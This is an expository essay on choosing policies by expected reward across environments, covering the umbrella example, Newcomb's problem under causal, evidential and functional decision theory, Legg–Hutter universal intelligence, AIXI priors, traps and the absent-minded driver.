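# Choosing policies by the reward they earn across many environments

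## Decision problems, policies and environments

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choice will lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses "agent" to mean anything capable of deliberation and action, usually a person. Under the orthodox theory, expected utility theory, an agent should put a number on how good each possible outcome would be, weight each number by its outcome's probability, and pick the option with the highest weighted average.

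People usually apply this rule to single acts at the moment of choice. One can also apply it to a whole policy, which specifies an action (or a probability for each action) for anything the agent might observe, and ask how much reward each policy earns across a range of environments. The two procedures often lead to the same behaviour, but philosophers think they lead to different behaviour in some well-known cases.

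### One act at a time

A walker has to decide whether to bring an umbrella. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through, rain has probability 0.6. With the umbrella the walker stays dry but has to carry the thing, which has utility 5 in any weather. Without it the walker either gets wet (utility 0) or strolls along dry and with free hands (utility 10). The expected utilities are:

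- take the umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
- leave it at home: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

So the walker should take the umbrella. This choice depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. If the utilities change from 5, 0 and 10 to 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same ranking, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Anyone who averages scores, whether over the weather or over environments, therefore needs a scale on which the gaps between scores are meaningful.

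The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory is the best-known account of choice under uncertainty, described such problems in terms that fit naturally into a table. Each row is an act, each column is a state of the world, which the agent cannot control, and each entry is the outcome of that act in that state. Savage counted any function from states to outcomes as an act. His list therefore includes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an "act" that nobody could choose to perform, on which the walker has a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. A list of policies is more realistic, because a policy can only use what the agent observes and can do.

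### From acts to policies

Suppose the walker now hears a forecast before going out. There are two possible observations (a forecast of rain or of dry weather) and two actions (take the umbrella or leave it). A deterministic policy picks one action for each observation, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 policies: always take the umbrella, always leave it, follow the forecast, or do the opposite of what it suggests.

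Suppose also that the walker has just moved house and does not know what the local weather, or the local weather station, is like. An environment is whatever takes in the agent's behaviour and returns observations and reward, and the set of environments over which someone compares policies is the environment class. Let the class have three members, with the original utilities of 5, 0 and 10 as rewards:

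| Policy | Rain 60%, forecast right 90% of the time | Rain 60%, forecast a coin toss | Rain 20%, forecast a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always leave | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Follow the forecast | 6.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Do the opposite | 2.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 |

Each entry is a value, the expected total reward of that policy in that environment. Since the example has only one walk, the total is the reward from that walk. The 6.5 in the first column adds up three cases. With these figures, the station forecasts rain 58% of the time (correctly in 54% of cases and wrongly in 4%), and the walker who follows it carries the umbrella and gets 5, which contributes 2.9. In another 36% of cases, the station correctly forecasts dry weather and the walker gets 10, which contributes 3.6. In the remaining 6%, the walker is soaked and gets 0.

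Doing the opposite of the forecast never beats following it, so the walker can cross out that row without knowing which environment is the real one. Each of the other three rows is best in one column, so the walker needs a rule for combining the columns to choose among them. The rule could be a weighted average, or it could use regret, which is a policy's shortfall from the best value attainable in the same environment.

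The table omits "take the umbrella exactly when it is going to rain", which would be worth 7 in the first column. It is not a policy, because the walker sees the forecast but not the coming weather.

The table gives each policy's ex ante value, meaning its value before any observation. The walker could instead wait for the forecast and then choose an act. In the first environment, a forecast of rain raises the probability of rain to about 93%, so leaving the umbrella is worth about 0.7 and taking it is worth 5. A dry forecast lowers the probability to about 14%, and leaving the umbrella is then worth about 8.6. A walker who waits and then maximises therefore follows the forecast, which is also the best policy in that environment's column. The two methods agree because the weather does not depend on the walker's policy, so the best acts after each observation together make up the best policy.

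*Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026), an essay on decision theory, puts the comparison into the form of a computer program. A policy is a function that receives observations and returns actions. An environment is a function that receives a policy and returns a utility. The best policy is then

Policy* = argmax Env(Policy),

where "argmax" means the policy for which the result is largest. The environment function has the entire policy as its input, so its result can depend on more than the actions that the policy produces, which leaves room for policy-dependent environments.

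This search is usually infeasible in practice, as noted in the essay. Even in the umbrella problem, the number of policies grows quickly. For two walks, a deterministic policy must specify one of two actions for each of the two possible first forecasts and each of the four possible pairs of forecasts, so there are 2^6 = 64 policies. If the walker can randomise, there are infinitely many.

Longer problems can also be drawn as a tree, in which each branching point is a choice or the arrival of new information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this tree (the "extensive form" of a sequential problem) with the table (the "normal form" of a one-off choice), and reports that the relationship between them is controversial. A policy is one way to connect them, because it is a complete plan for the tree written as a single row of the table.

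### Markov decision processes and reinforcement learning

Computer scientists often describe an environment as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a reward and moves to a new state. The process is called "Markov" because the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and the action, not on earlier history. When the agent sees only a clue to the state, as the walker sees a forecast, the process is partially observable, and a good policy may need to remember past observations.

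Rewards may go on arriving for a long time, so the usual objective discounts later ones. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

and the value of a policy is the expectation of this sum. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts for 8.1.

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a policy to increase its total reward. The learner tries actions, records the rewards that follow, and adjusts the policy to earn more. It uses experience to estimate the parts of the table of policies and values that it needs, so it does not have to start with the full table. Researchers have used this approach to train programs to play board games and control robots.

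### Newcomb's problem

Carrying an umbrella neither causes rain nor is evidence of it, so the walker's calculation is the same under causal and evidential reasoning. In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published a case where the choice between them matters. He named it after William Newcomb, the physicist who devised it.

An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. If she predicted one-boxing, she put the million in the opaque box; if she predicted two-boxing, she left it empty. The agent knows all of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the payoffs as follows:

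| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Three decision theories come up often in discussions of the problem, and each has its own way of calculating the expected utility of an act. For simplicity, we treat dollars as units of utility.

**Causal decision theory (CDT)** is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The predictor has already made her prediction, and nothing the agent does now can change it. If the opaque box is full with probability p, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. A causal decision theorist therefore takes both boxes.

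**Evidential decision theory (EDT)** is the view that one should choose the act with the highest expected utility, conditional on performing it. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice is evidence about the prediction. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing has an expected payoff of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while two-boxing has 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so an evidential decision theorist takes one box.

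*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes **functional decision theory (FDT)**, under which an agent should choose as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. The predictor has an accurate model of how the agent decides, so the agent treats her prediction and its own choice as two results of one calculation. The opaque box is 99% likely to be full if the result is "one box" and 99% likely to be empty if it is "both", so a functional decision theorist takes one box too.

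EDT and FDT agree here for different reasons, but they disagree in a second case from Yudkowsky and Soares. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. The agent enjoys smoking. In the standard telling, an evidential decision theorist refrains because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. A causal decision theorist smokes because refraining would not remove the lesion. A functional decision theorist also smokes, because a lesion, unlike a predictor, does not model anyone's decision.

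Newcomb's problem also fits into a table of policies. The agent has no observations that distinguish one case from another, so there are just two deterministic policies, "one-box" and "two-box". In an environment with a 99% reliable predictor, their values are $990,000 and $11,000. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) call choosing the higher-valued policy "ex ante policy optimisation" and group it with EDT as a prescription to one-box. In the payoff table above, each column is a possible prediction, already settled when the agent chooses. In the policy table, the prediction happens inside the environment, so changing the row changes what the predictor is likely to do. People who agree on every number can still disagree about which table should guide an agent already facing the boxes.

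### Acts, policies and agents

The AI theorist Cole Wyeth sorts theories of rational choice by what they rank. An action theory ranks acts, treating the decision-maker as separate from the rest of the world and leaving out its inner workings. He puts causal decision theory (CDT) in this group. A policy theory ranks policies, on the assumption that facts about the policy may affect the environment other than through the agent's actions. He puts functional decision theory (FDT) and some versions of evidential decision theory (EDT) in this group. An agent theory ranks whole agents that someone might build, treating them as physical things with limited computing power that can break or run out of memory.

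The third question is much wider than the second and can have odd answers. Wyeth gives the example that if a flood is coming, the best thing to build may be a boat. He doubts that policy theory has found a useful application in industry and regards action theory as the more practical starting point.

The subject here is the second level, the choice of a policy, in a slightly broader sense than Wyeth's. It includes environments that respond only to actions, like the walker's weather, as well as those that contain a predictor.

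The first step is to specify the environments, including how much of the agent each one can respond to. The next is to decide whether to score single acts or whole policies, since the two can lead to different choices. An agent that has found a best policy must then decide whether to keep following it once observations arrive. If different policies score best in different environments, as in the walker's table, a rule is needed to combine the scores. An agent that cannot list and compare its policies must learn a good one from experience, and the learned policy must then be tested in environments where it never trained.

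## Specifying the environments and how much of the agent they respond to

A table of policies and values has one column per environment. Whoever builds the table has to choose which environments to include, how much weight to give each, and what each may react to. In the walker's table, the environments reacted only to whether the walker carried an umbrella, but some environments react to more of the agent than that.

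### Actions, policies and programs

A vending machine responds only to actions. It drops a chocolate bar when somebody presses the right button, regardless of what that person would have pressed if the chocolate had run out.

Suppose a man asks an old friend for a loan. She knows him well and lends only if she expects him to pay her back. Her answer depends on what he would do once he had the money, so it depends on his policy. If she refuses, he never has a loan to repay or default on, but his policy for that situation is still why she refused.

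An environment can also respond to the program that implements the policy. Two navigation apps might give a driver identical directions on every possible journey, while one of them computes so heavily that it drains the phone's battery halfway there. The driver is better off with the other app, even though both have the same policy.

Most of the theory of reinforcement learning deals with environments that respond to actions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, make this assumption explicit by requiring environments to be "chronological", which means that what the agent observes now cannot depend on what it does later. The friend breaks this rule, since the loan arrives (or doesn't) before any repayment. Newcomb's problem is a borderline case. The agent can't see inside the opaque box before choosing, so one can describe the problem as a machine that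 pays out the million 99% of the time after one-boxing and 1% of the time after two-boxing. This description leaves out the prediction but gives each deterministic policy the same value as before.

### Newcomb's problem as a program

The program-search essay introduced earlier, which looks for the policy with the highest Env(policy), keeps the prediction in view. If the predictor is perfect, the environment program can represent her by simply running the agent's policy:

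1. Put $1,000 in the transparent box.
2. Run the policy and record its output as the prediction.
3. If the prediction is "one-box", put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. Otherwise leave it empty.
4. Run the policy again and record its output as the agent's choice.
5. Return the contents of whatever the agent took.

Env(one-box) is then $1,000,000 and Env(two-box) is $1,000, so the search picks one-boxing. A fallible predictor needs only some random error in step 2.

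A prisoner's dilemma against an identical twin has almost the same program. Each player cooperates or defects, and defecting earns more whatever the other player does. In the essay's version, two cooperators get 10 each, two defectors get −5 each, and a lone defector gets 20 while the other player gets −20. The environment runs the policy twice, once for each twin, so the unequal outcomes never occur. It therefore returns 10 for cooperating and −5 for defecting, without needing a special rule about twins.

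The essay then adds a line between steps 4 and 5, an override that replaces the agent's choice with one from outside the policy. The prediction in step 2 takes no account of it. The payoffs now depend on both the policy and the override:

| | Override takes one box | Override takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Policy is "one-box", so the opaque box is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Policy is "two-box", so the opaque box is empty | $0 | $1,000 |

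In both rows, overriding to two boxes adds $1,000, which is exactly the causal decision theorist's argument. The agent earns the most by having a one-boxing policy and then overriding it. The essay illustrates this with a cosmic ray that flips a bit in the agent's hardware at the last moment, after the predictor has honestly predicted one-boxing, so the agent gets the money in both boxes.

The essay concludes from this that people who argue about Newcomb's problem are really arguing about the environment, and that both sides maximise, but over different programs. Two-boxing is right if the choice can come from something the predictor hasn't modelled, and one-boxing is right if it can't.

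This is partly convincing. One added line does reverse the answer, but it also raises the question of whether anything the predictor has missed can affect the agent's choice, a factual matter that informal descriptions of the problem tend to omit. She wouldn't miss a last-minute change of mind if she also models the agent's deliberation. She might miss the effect of a cosmic ray, but the agent can't choose to be hit by one.

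However, a causal decision theorist does not have to believe in the override. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine Carl, who follows CDT, walking away from a perfect predictor with $1,000. He says that if he had taken one box, he would have left with nothing, because the opaque box was empty. Carl knows that the predictor never errs, but she errs in his hypothetical because CDT assesses an act by changing the act and holding fixed whatever it does not cause. So Carl can accept the five-step program, agree that one-boxers leave with more money, and still take both boxes. He and a proponent of FDT can agree on the environment and still disagree about which hypotheticals should guide a choice.

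The maximising over Env(policy) happens outside the program, before the first line runs. A causal decision theorist in that position would choose one-boxing as well, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a CDT agent would gladly bind herself to it before the prediction if given the chance. But an agent already facing the boxes has reached step 4, and writing the environment as a function of the policy assumes that she should still choose as though she were outside the program.

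The essay acknowledges several limits. No computer can calculate the utility if the environment or the policy has to determine whether an arbitrary program will ever halt. According to the essay, this is unlikely to trouble practical agents, and a greater concern is endless mutual simulation, in which two agents try to predict each other by simulation and neither program ever returns an action. Possible remedies are policies that randomise and "reflective oracles", which are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. The essay also doesn't explain how an agent would get a correct program for its environment. Work on Newcomblike decision processes, which are Markov decision processes whose outcomes may depend on the policy, deals with agents that have to learn instead of starting with such a program.

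### Fair and unfair problems

If an environment can respond to the whole agent, it is easy to build one that favours any given decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a rule that always picks the action that comes first in the alphabet. It does badly nearly everywhere, but very well if a reliable predictor rewards exactly those agents who follow it and punishes everyone else. An environment can also be built to work against any given theory, by inspecting the agent's reasoning and penalising whoever uses that theory. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such problems exist for FDT too, and that no decision theory can do best in every possible setting.

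Defenders of two-boxing, including the philosopher James Joyce, say that Newcomb's problem is of this kind and rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor fills the box for everyone who will predictably take one box, whether they follow FDT, follow EDT or choose whichever option comes first alphabetically. They would compare decision theories only on what they informally call "fair problems", where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand.

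The final words of that definition make a game unfair if it responds to behaviour in some other problem, as when a mind reader pays $1,000,000 to anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. A mind reader who scans Carl's brain and punishes him for following CDT is also unfair, because she responds to the theory itself.

One could try to make this precise by requiring that any two agents with the same policy get the same payoff. That would exclude environments that respond to the program, but an example from Yudkowsky and Soares shows that it would still allow games that a particular agent is bound to lose. Fiona follows FDT, and somebody has a copy of her and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. Say there are two buttons and the copy presses the left one. For Carl, left pays nothing and right pays $100, so he presses right. Fiona cannot get the $100, because her copy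 presses whichever button she settles on. The game still meets the requirement, because the payoff depends only on which button a player presses.

Banning environments that contain a copy of the agent would also exclude the twin prisoner's dilemma, and probably Newcomb's problem, since the predictor's accurate model of the agent plays much the same part as a copy. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing Fiona's result with Carl's in a matching game, where Carl has to act differently from a copy of himself. They say they do not know how to construct the matching game in a principled way in general, or whether one always exists.

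They also report that they have failed to construct any intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival. That is weak evidence, since it comes from the theory's inventors and rests on their own intuitions about fairness. *On Functional Decision Theory*, by someone who refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, reports that the journal rejected it and that he considers the theory wrong. Until there is an agreed definition of fairness, a claim that one theory beats another "on fair problems" depends on which problems the person making it counts as fair.

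### Weighting every computable environment

Using only environments that respond just to actions avoids the fairness problem, but there are still infinitely many of them. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed including every one that a computer could simulate. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) starts from an informal definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

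In a game that illustrates the set-up, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns $1 for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one, which earns 50 cents a round on average. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, always guessing one earns 32 cents and always guessing two earns 64 cents. A policy that counts heads for a while and then settles on the better guess will do nearly as well as possible with either pair of coins. A wide environment class therefore favours policies that learn.

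Legg and Hutter also have to compare early rewards with late ones. In one of their examples, one agent earns 0.9 at every step, while another explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2 per step, and then earns 1.0 at every step. After 100 steps the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 steps the explorer leads by 936 to 900. A discount factor would settle such cases, but only by fixing how far ahead an agent should look. They prefer to admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so that each environment sets its own weighting of early and late reward.

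The score of a policy π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all the computable environments μ and V(π, μ) is the value of the policy in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ on some chosen universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. An environment with a 10-bit description gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description gets about one in a million.

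The reason for favouring short programs is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the measure also does not translate directly into a practical test, because it is only asymptotically computable, meaning that a computer can approach the score without ever finishing the calculation.

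### What a weighted sum guarantees

In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter had already worked out what an agent gains by maximising such a sum. He allows any finite or countable class of environments (countable means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on) and any positive weights that add up to 1. The policy with the highest weighted sum is always Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Such a policy would have a higher weighted sum, but the chosen policy already has the highest. In the walker's table, doing the opposite of the forecast is not Pareto-optimal.

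Hutter also gives a limit on how much an agent could gain by switching to another policy. Suppose two environments have weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the other policy does worse by some amount in the first environment, it can do better in the second by at most four times that amount.

Pareto optimality is a weak requirement, since a policy can meet it by being excellent in one obscure environment. Hutter calls a policy **self-optimising** if it meets a stronger requirement, that its average reward approaches the best attainable average in every environment in the class. Some classes have no self-optimising policy. Hutter's main theorem is that if a class has one, then maximising the weighted sum gives a self-optimising policy.

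The weights therefore don't matter in the long run for such a class, although they can matter for a long time before that. If some policy comes within a certain distance of the best value in every environment in the class, Hutter's theorem guarantees that the weighted-sum policy comes within that distance divided by the true environment's weight. If that weight is one in a million, the theorem allows a shortfall up to a million times larger.

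His main example is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes, where some policy visits every state over and over, so no mistake permanently prevents the agent from reaching any state. A simple method works here. With m steps to go, the agent acts at random for roughly m^(2/3) of them, estimates how the environment works, and then follows the best policy for that estimate. With a million steps, it would explore for about 10,000 of them, or 1%.

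### Traps

Now take a class of two environments, A and B, in which mistakes are permanent. The agent's first move is left or right, and it makes this move without any information about which environment it is in. In A, going left earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, and going right earns 0 forever. In B, the rewards are reversed.

| First move | Average reward in A | Average reward in B |
|---|---|---|
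| Left | 1 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 1 |
| Left with probability q | q | 1 − q |

The best attainable average is 1 in each environment, and no policy attains it in both. The first reward tells the agent exactly where it is, but by then the knowledge is useless. The two averages always add up to 1, so every policy here is Pareto-optimal. If the weights are equal, every policy also has the same weighted sum, and if A has a weight of 0.51, the agent should go left for certain. (Maximin and minimax regret, which look at worst cases, would choose differently.)

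If the agent could go back, this difficulty would not arise. It could try left, notice a reward of 0, and switch. This would take a step or two and leave its long-run average reward at 1 in both environments.

Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, ask how far environments must allow recovery from mistakes for one policy to do best in all of them. They call an environment recoverable if, after any finite run of actions, the agent can still reach the best long-run average reward. Strictly, they mean the best upper limit of the average, so the agent's average only has to keep returning close to the best level. Recoverability alone does not guarantee that a self-optimising policy exists, because recovery might take too long.

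Suppose an agent is on a ladder where the bottom rung gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other rungs give nothing. After climbing for k steps, the agent needs another k to get back down, so its losses grow in proportion to the time it spent exploring. If a single action returns it to the bottom, it loses little on the way back, however high it climbed. Ryabko and Hutter's condition of **value stability** requires this kind of quick recovery. An agent that has acted badly for k steps must be able to catch up with one that acted perfectly throughout, apart from a loss that grows more slowly than k.

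Every countable class of value-stable environments provably has a self-optimising policy. The method for constructing one is easiest to follow when nothing is random. The agent starts by assuming that it is in the first environment on its list, and acts accordingly. From time to time it tests whether it is in another environment where it could earn a higher average reward. It rules out any hypothesis that its experience contradicts, then goes back to collecting reward. Because it loses little reward in recovering from each test, the tests don't lower its long-run average.

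Ryabko and Hutter give an example showing that the condition on losses can hardly be relaxed. Action *a* always gives a reward of 1, and action *b* normally gives 0. In some environments, though, *b* starts to give 2 once the agent has played *a* often enough and has then played *b* more times in a row than it has played *a* in total. To do well in all the environments, an agent has to keep making very long runs of *b* in case the reward rises to 2. In the one environment where it never does, these runs repeatedly bring the agent's average reward down to a half or lower, when always playing *a* would have given an average of 1.

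It also matters whether the set of environments is countable. Even in a game of predicting the next symbol in a fixed sequence, where no mistake does lasting damage, no deterministic policy can learn every sequence, because for each policy there is a sequence that differs from its prediction at every step. Ryabko and Hutter do not regard the restriction to countable sets as serious in practice, because the computable environments are countable.

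For environments with traps, they define a weaker target, the average reward that remains attainable even after the worst possible start. Under conditions like the earlier ones, a single policy can reach that target in every environment of a countable class. In the left-or-right example, the target is 0, and every policy meets it.

### How much the weights decide

The class of all computable environments is full of traps, so the weights matter a lot, and rationality alone does not seem to determine them. In *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) consider an agent with an opinion on every possible bet and require its opinions to be coherent (for example, if it accepts two bets separately, it must accept them together). They show that such an agent chooses as if it had assigned probabilities. A policy's row of values works like a bet on which environment is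 real. Under a further continuity condition, the agent therefore ranks policies by a weighted sum of their values, but the axioms do not determine the weights.

Even the choice of scale can change the weights. Sunehag and Hutter show that, at the outset, scoring each policy by its share of the best attainable value is equivalent to adding up raw rewards with different weights. If the best value is 1 in one environment and 0.1 in another, weighting the shares equally makes a unit of reward in the second count ten times as much.

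The weights in Legg and Hutter's formula depend on the choice of universal Turing machine, since a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. This hardly matters for pure prediction, because switching machines changes the bound on the number of errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter studied AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that maximises the weighted sum over all computable environments, and found that nothing similar holds for agents that act.

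Leike and Hutter's argument uses what they call a dogmatic prior. They take any computable policy, however silly, and construct an environment that behaves exactly like the original weighted mixture of environments while the agent follows that policy, but pays 0 forever once it deviates. They call this outcome "hell". They give the new environment a weight of 1/2 and the original mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. An agent that follows the policy sees the same things in either case, so it never gets evidence against the threat of hell.

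If ε is 0.1, the agent's relative confidence in the threat stays at about 91%. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so deviating is worth at most about 0.09 overall, even if it would earn 1 in the original mixture. The agent will therefore follow the silly policy whenever it expects that policy to earn more than 0.1.

This prior still gives every computable environment a positive weight, so the definition of a universal prior allows it. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective", because changing the machine can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum, or any computable policy's score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They also prove that every policy is Pareto-optimal in the class of all computable environments, so Hutter's guarantee of Pareto optimality is correct but excludes no policy in that setting. Roughly, if two policies ever act differently,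 some computable environment leads up to that moment and then rewards one of them and punishes the other.

Leike and Hutter know of no accepted criterion for choosing a "natural" machine that might avoid such weights. They do concede that one of their constructions, which makes every policy equally good for an agent with a finite lifetime, uses an unnatural machine whose shortest program is longer than that lifetime. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the dogmatic prior to classes of environments that do not contain their own weighted mixture, by giving each environment a heavily weighted double that punishes any departure from the chosen policy.

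Leike and Hutter suggest that making the agent explore more than is optimal under its weights can reduce the damage from a bad prior. In a class with traps, though, an agent that deviates to test whether the punishment is real may incur it.

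## When the best policy and the best single action differ

Because the number of possible policies grows so quickly, scoring one action at a time and combining the best ones into a policy would be easier. This works if the environment responds only to the agent's actions and the agent remembers everything it has seen and done. Otherwise, the best policy can include actions that look like mistakes when scored individually, and combining only actions that look right can produce a poor policy.

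### Working backwards

Return to the walker in the first environment of the umbrella table, where rain has a probability of 60% and the forecast is right 90% of the time. Suppose the walker now has to pay 1 unit of utility to hear the forecast. There are four decision points, with two actions at each, so there are 16 deterministic policies. Backward induction finds the best one by starting with the choices that come last:

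1. After a forecast of rain, taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it 0.7, so the walker takes it.
2. After a dry forecast, leaving it is worth 8.6 and taking it 5, so the walker leaves it.
3. With no forecast, taking it is worth 5 and leaving it 4, so the walker takes it.
4. Buying the forecast leads to steps 1 and 2, which are worth 6.5 on average, or 5.5 after the fee. Not buying leads to step 3, which is worth 5. The walker buys it.

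Four comparisons have identified the best of 16 policies. The number of comparisons avoided grows with the length of the problem. For example, the two-walk version had 64 deterministic policies but only six decision points.

Game theorists call the memory condition perfect recall. If an agent with perfect recall can't tell two situations apart, it has seen and done the same things on the way to both. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe the standard result for such agents as the "no single improvement" property, meaning that a policy is optimal if the agent can't gain at any decision point by changing only what it does there.

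The check has to include decision points that the policy avoids. Suppose a walker refuses the forecast and takes the umbrella, but would have done the opposite of any forecast he bought. With that plan, buying is worth 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, so refusing, which is worth 5, looks right. His only mistake is in what he would do after a purchase he never makes. Backward induction reveals this mistake because it settles those later choices first.

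The agent's goals also have to stay the same over time. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, point out that an agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead may abandon its own plans, because its horizon moves forward with every step. They avoid this by giving the agent a fixed lifetime.

### Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor

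Newcomb's problem breaks the requirement that the environment respond only to actions, at least if the description of the environment includes the prediction. Let the predictor be right with probability a, whichever policy the agent has. The two deterministic policies are then worth:

- one-boxing: $1,000,000 × a
- two-boxing: $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − a)

| Accuracy a | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
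|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The best policy switches from two-boxing to one-boxing when the predictor's accuracy reaches 50.05%, barely better than a coin toss. This threshold is 1/2 plus the small prize divided by twice the large one, so it would be 55% with $10,000 in the opaque box and 75% with $2,000.

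Everitt and colleagues therefore argue that problems with the same structure are fairly common. Spouses predict each other's faithfulness, and employers predict whether their staff can be trusted. These predictions are often wrong, but they are much better than chance, and a lot may depend on them.

Causal decision theory ranks two-boxing above one-boxing however accurate the predictor is, because taking both boxes always adds $1,000. A causal decision theorist who knows that he will two-box, and that the predictor is 99% accurate, gives the opaque box a 1% chance of being full. He therefore values one-boxing at $10,000 and two-boxing at $11,000. He is right about his own prospects, since two-boxers get $11,000 on average. But he uses the same probability of a full box for both acts, while a comparison of policies uses a separate probability for each policy.

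In Everitt and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it two-boxes. The fine makes one-boxing the better act whatever the opaque box contains. A causal agent therefore signs if it can do so before the prediction. With a 99% accurate predictor, it expects to end up with $690,000 instead of $11,000. An evidential agent would one-box anyway, so it doesn't need the contract.

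### Forgetting

The other condition, memory, can fail in an environment that responds only to actions. In an example adapted from Piccione and Rubinstein, a man puts his passport in the left or the right drawer and later forgets which. When his airport taxi arrives, he has time to open only one drawer. His reward is 2 if he finds the passport in the right drawer, 1 if he finds it in the left drawer, which is damp, and 0 if he finds nothing.

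Suppose his policy is "left, then left". If he changed only where he puts the passport, or only where he looks, he wouldn't find it. Neither change helps on its own, even though "right, then right" is worth twice as much. With perfect recall this couldn't happen, because he would look wherever he had put the passport, so he could choose the better drawer when putting it away.

In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, a driver sits in a bar planning his way home. The second exit on the highway leads to his house, for a payoff of 4. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both he ends up at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

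He can't plan to do different things at two junctions he can't tell apart. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1, so no deterministic policy ever gets him home. But he can randomise. If he continues with probability p at each junction, his expected payoff is

(1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Even tossing a coin at each junction would give him 1.25.

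The game theorist John Isbell showed in 1957 that randomising can beat every deterministic policy only if the agent may face the same decision twice in one run without knowing it, as the driver does. Isbell thought of the decision-maker as an organisation whose members share the same interests, act at different times, and follow one simple instruction because they can't easily communicate.

### The driver at the junction

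The driver sets off intending to continue with probability 2/3, and reaches a junction. To assess an action there, he needs a self-locating belief, which is a belief about where he is in a world whose layout he already knows. Over 300 trips with this policy, he would reach the first junction 300 times and the second 200 times. So 60% of his arrivals are at the first junction, and he assigns probability 0.6 to being there.

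If he exits now, he gets 0 if he is at the first junction and 4 if he is at the second, so exiting is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues from the first junction, he reaches the second, where he exits with probability 1/3, so continuing from the first is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. Continuing is therefore also worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

The two actions are equally good, so the driver has no reason to depart from his plan of mixing them. The best policy is therefore consistent with choosing the best single action each time.

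The test depends on an assumption about what the driver can change. It assumes that whatever he does now, he will follow the old policy if he comes to another junction. Suppose he thinks instead that a new probability p would apply both here and at any later junction. The expected payoff is then

0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p),

which is 1.6 at p = 2/3 but rises to 1.8 at p = 1/3. He seems to gain by continuing less often. Yet a driver who uses p = 1/3 for the whole trip averages only 1, which is worse than the original 4/3. The calculation at the junction goes wrong as a guide to policy because it counts some effects twice. On a trip past both junctions, it credits the driver at the first junction with what happens at the second, and then credits the driver at the second with it again.

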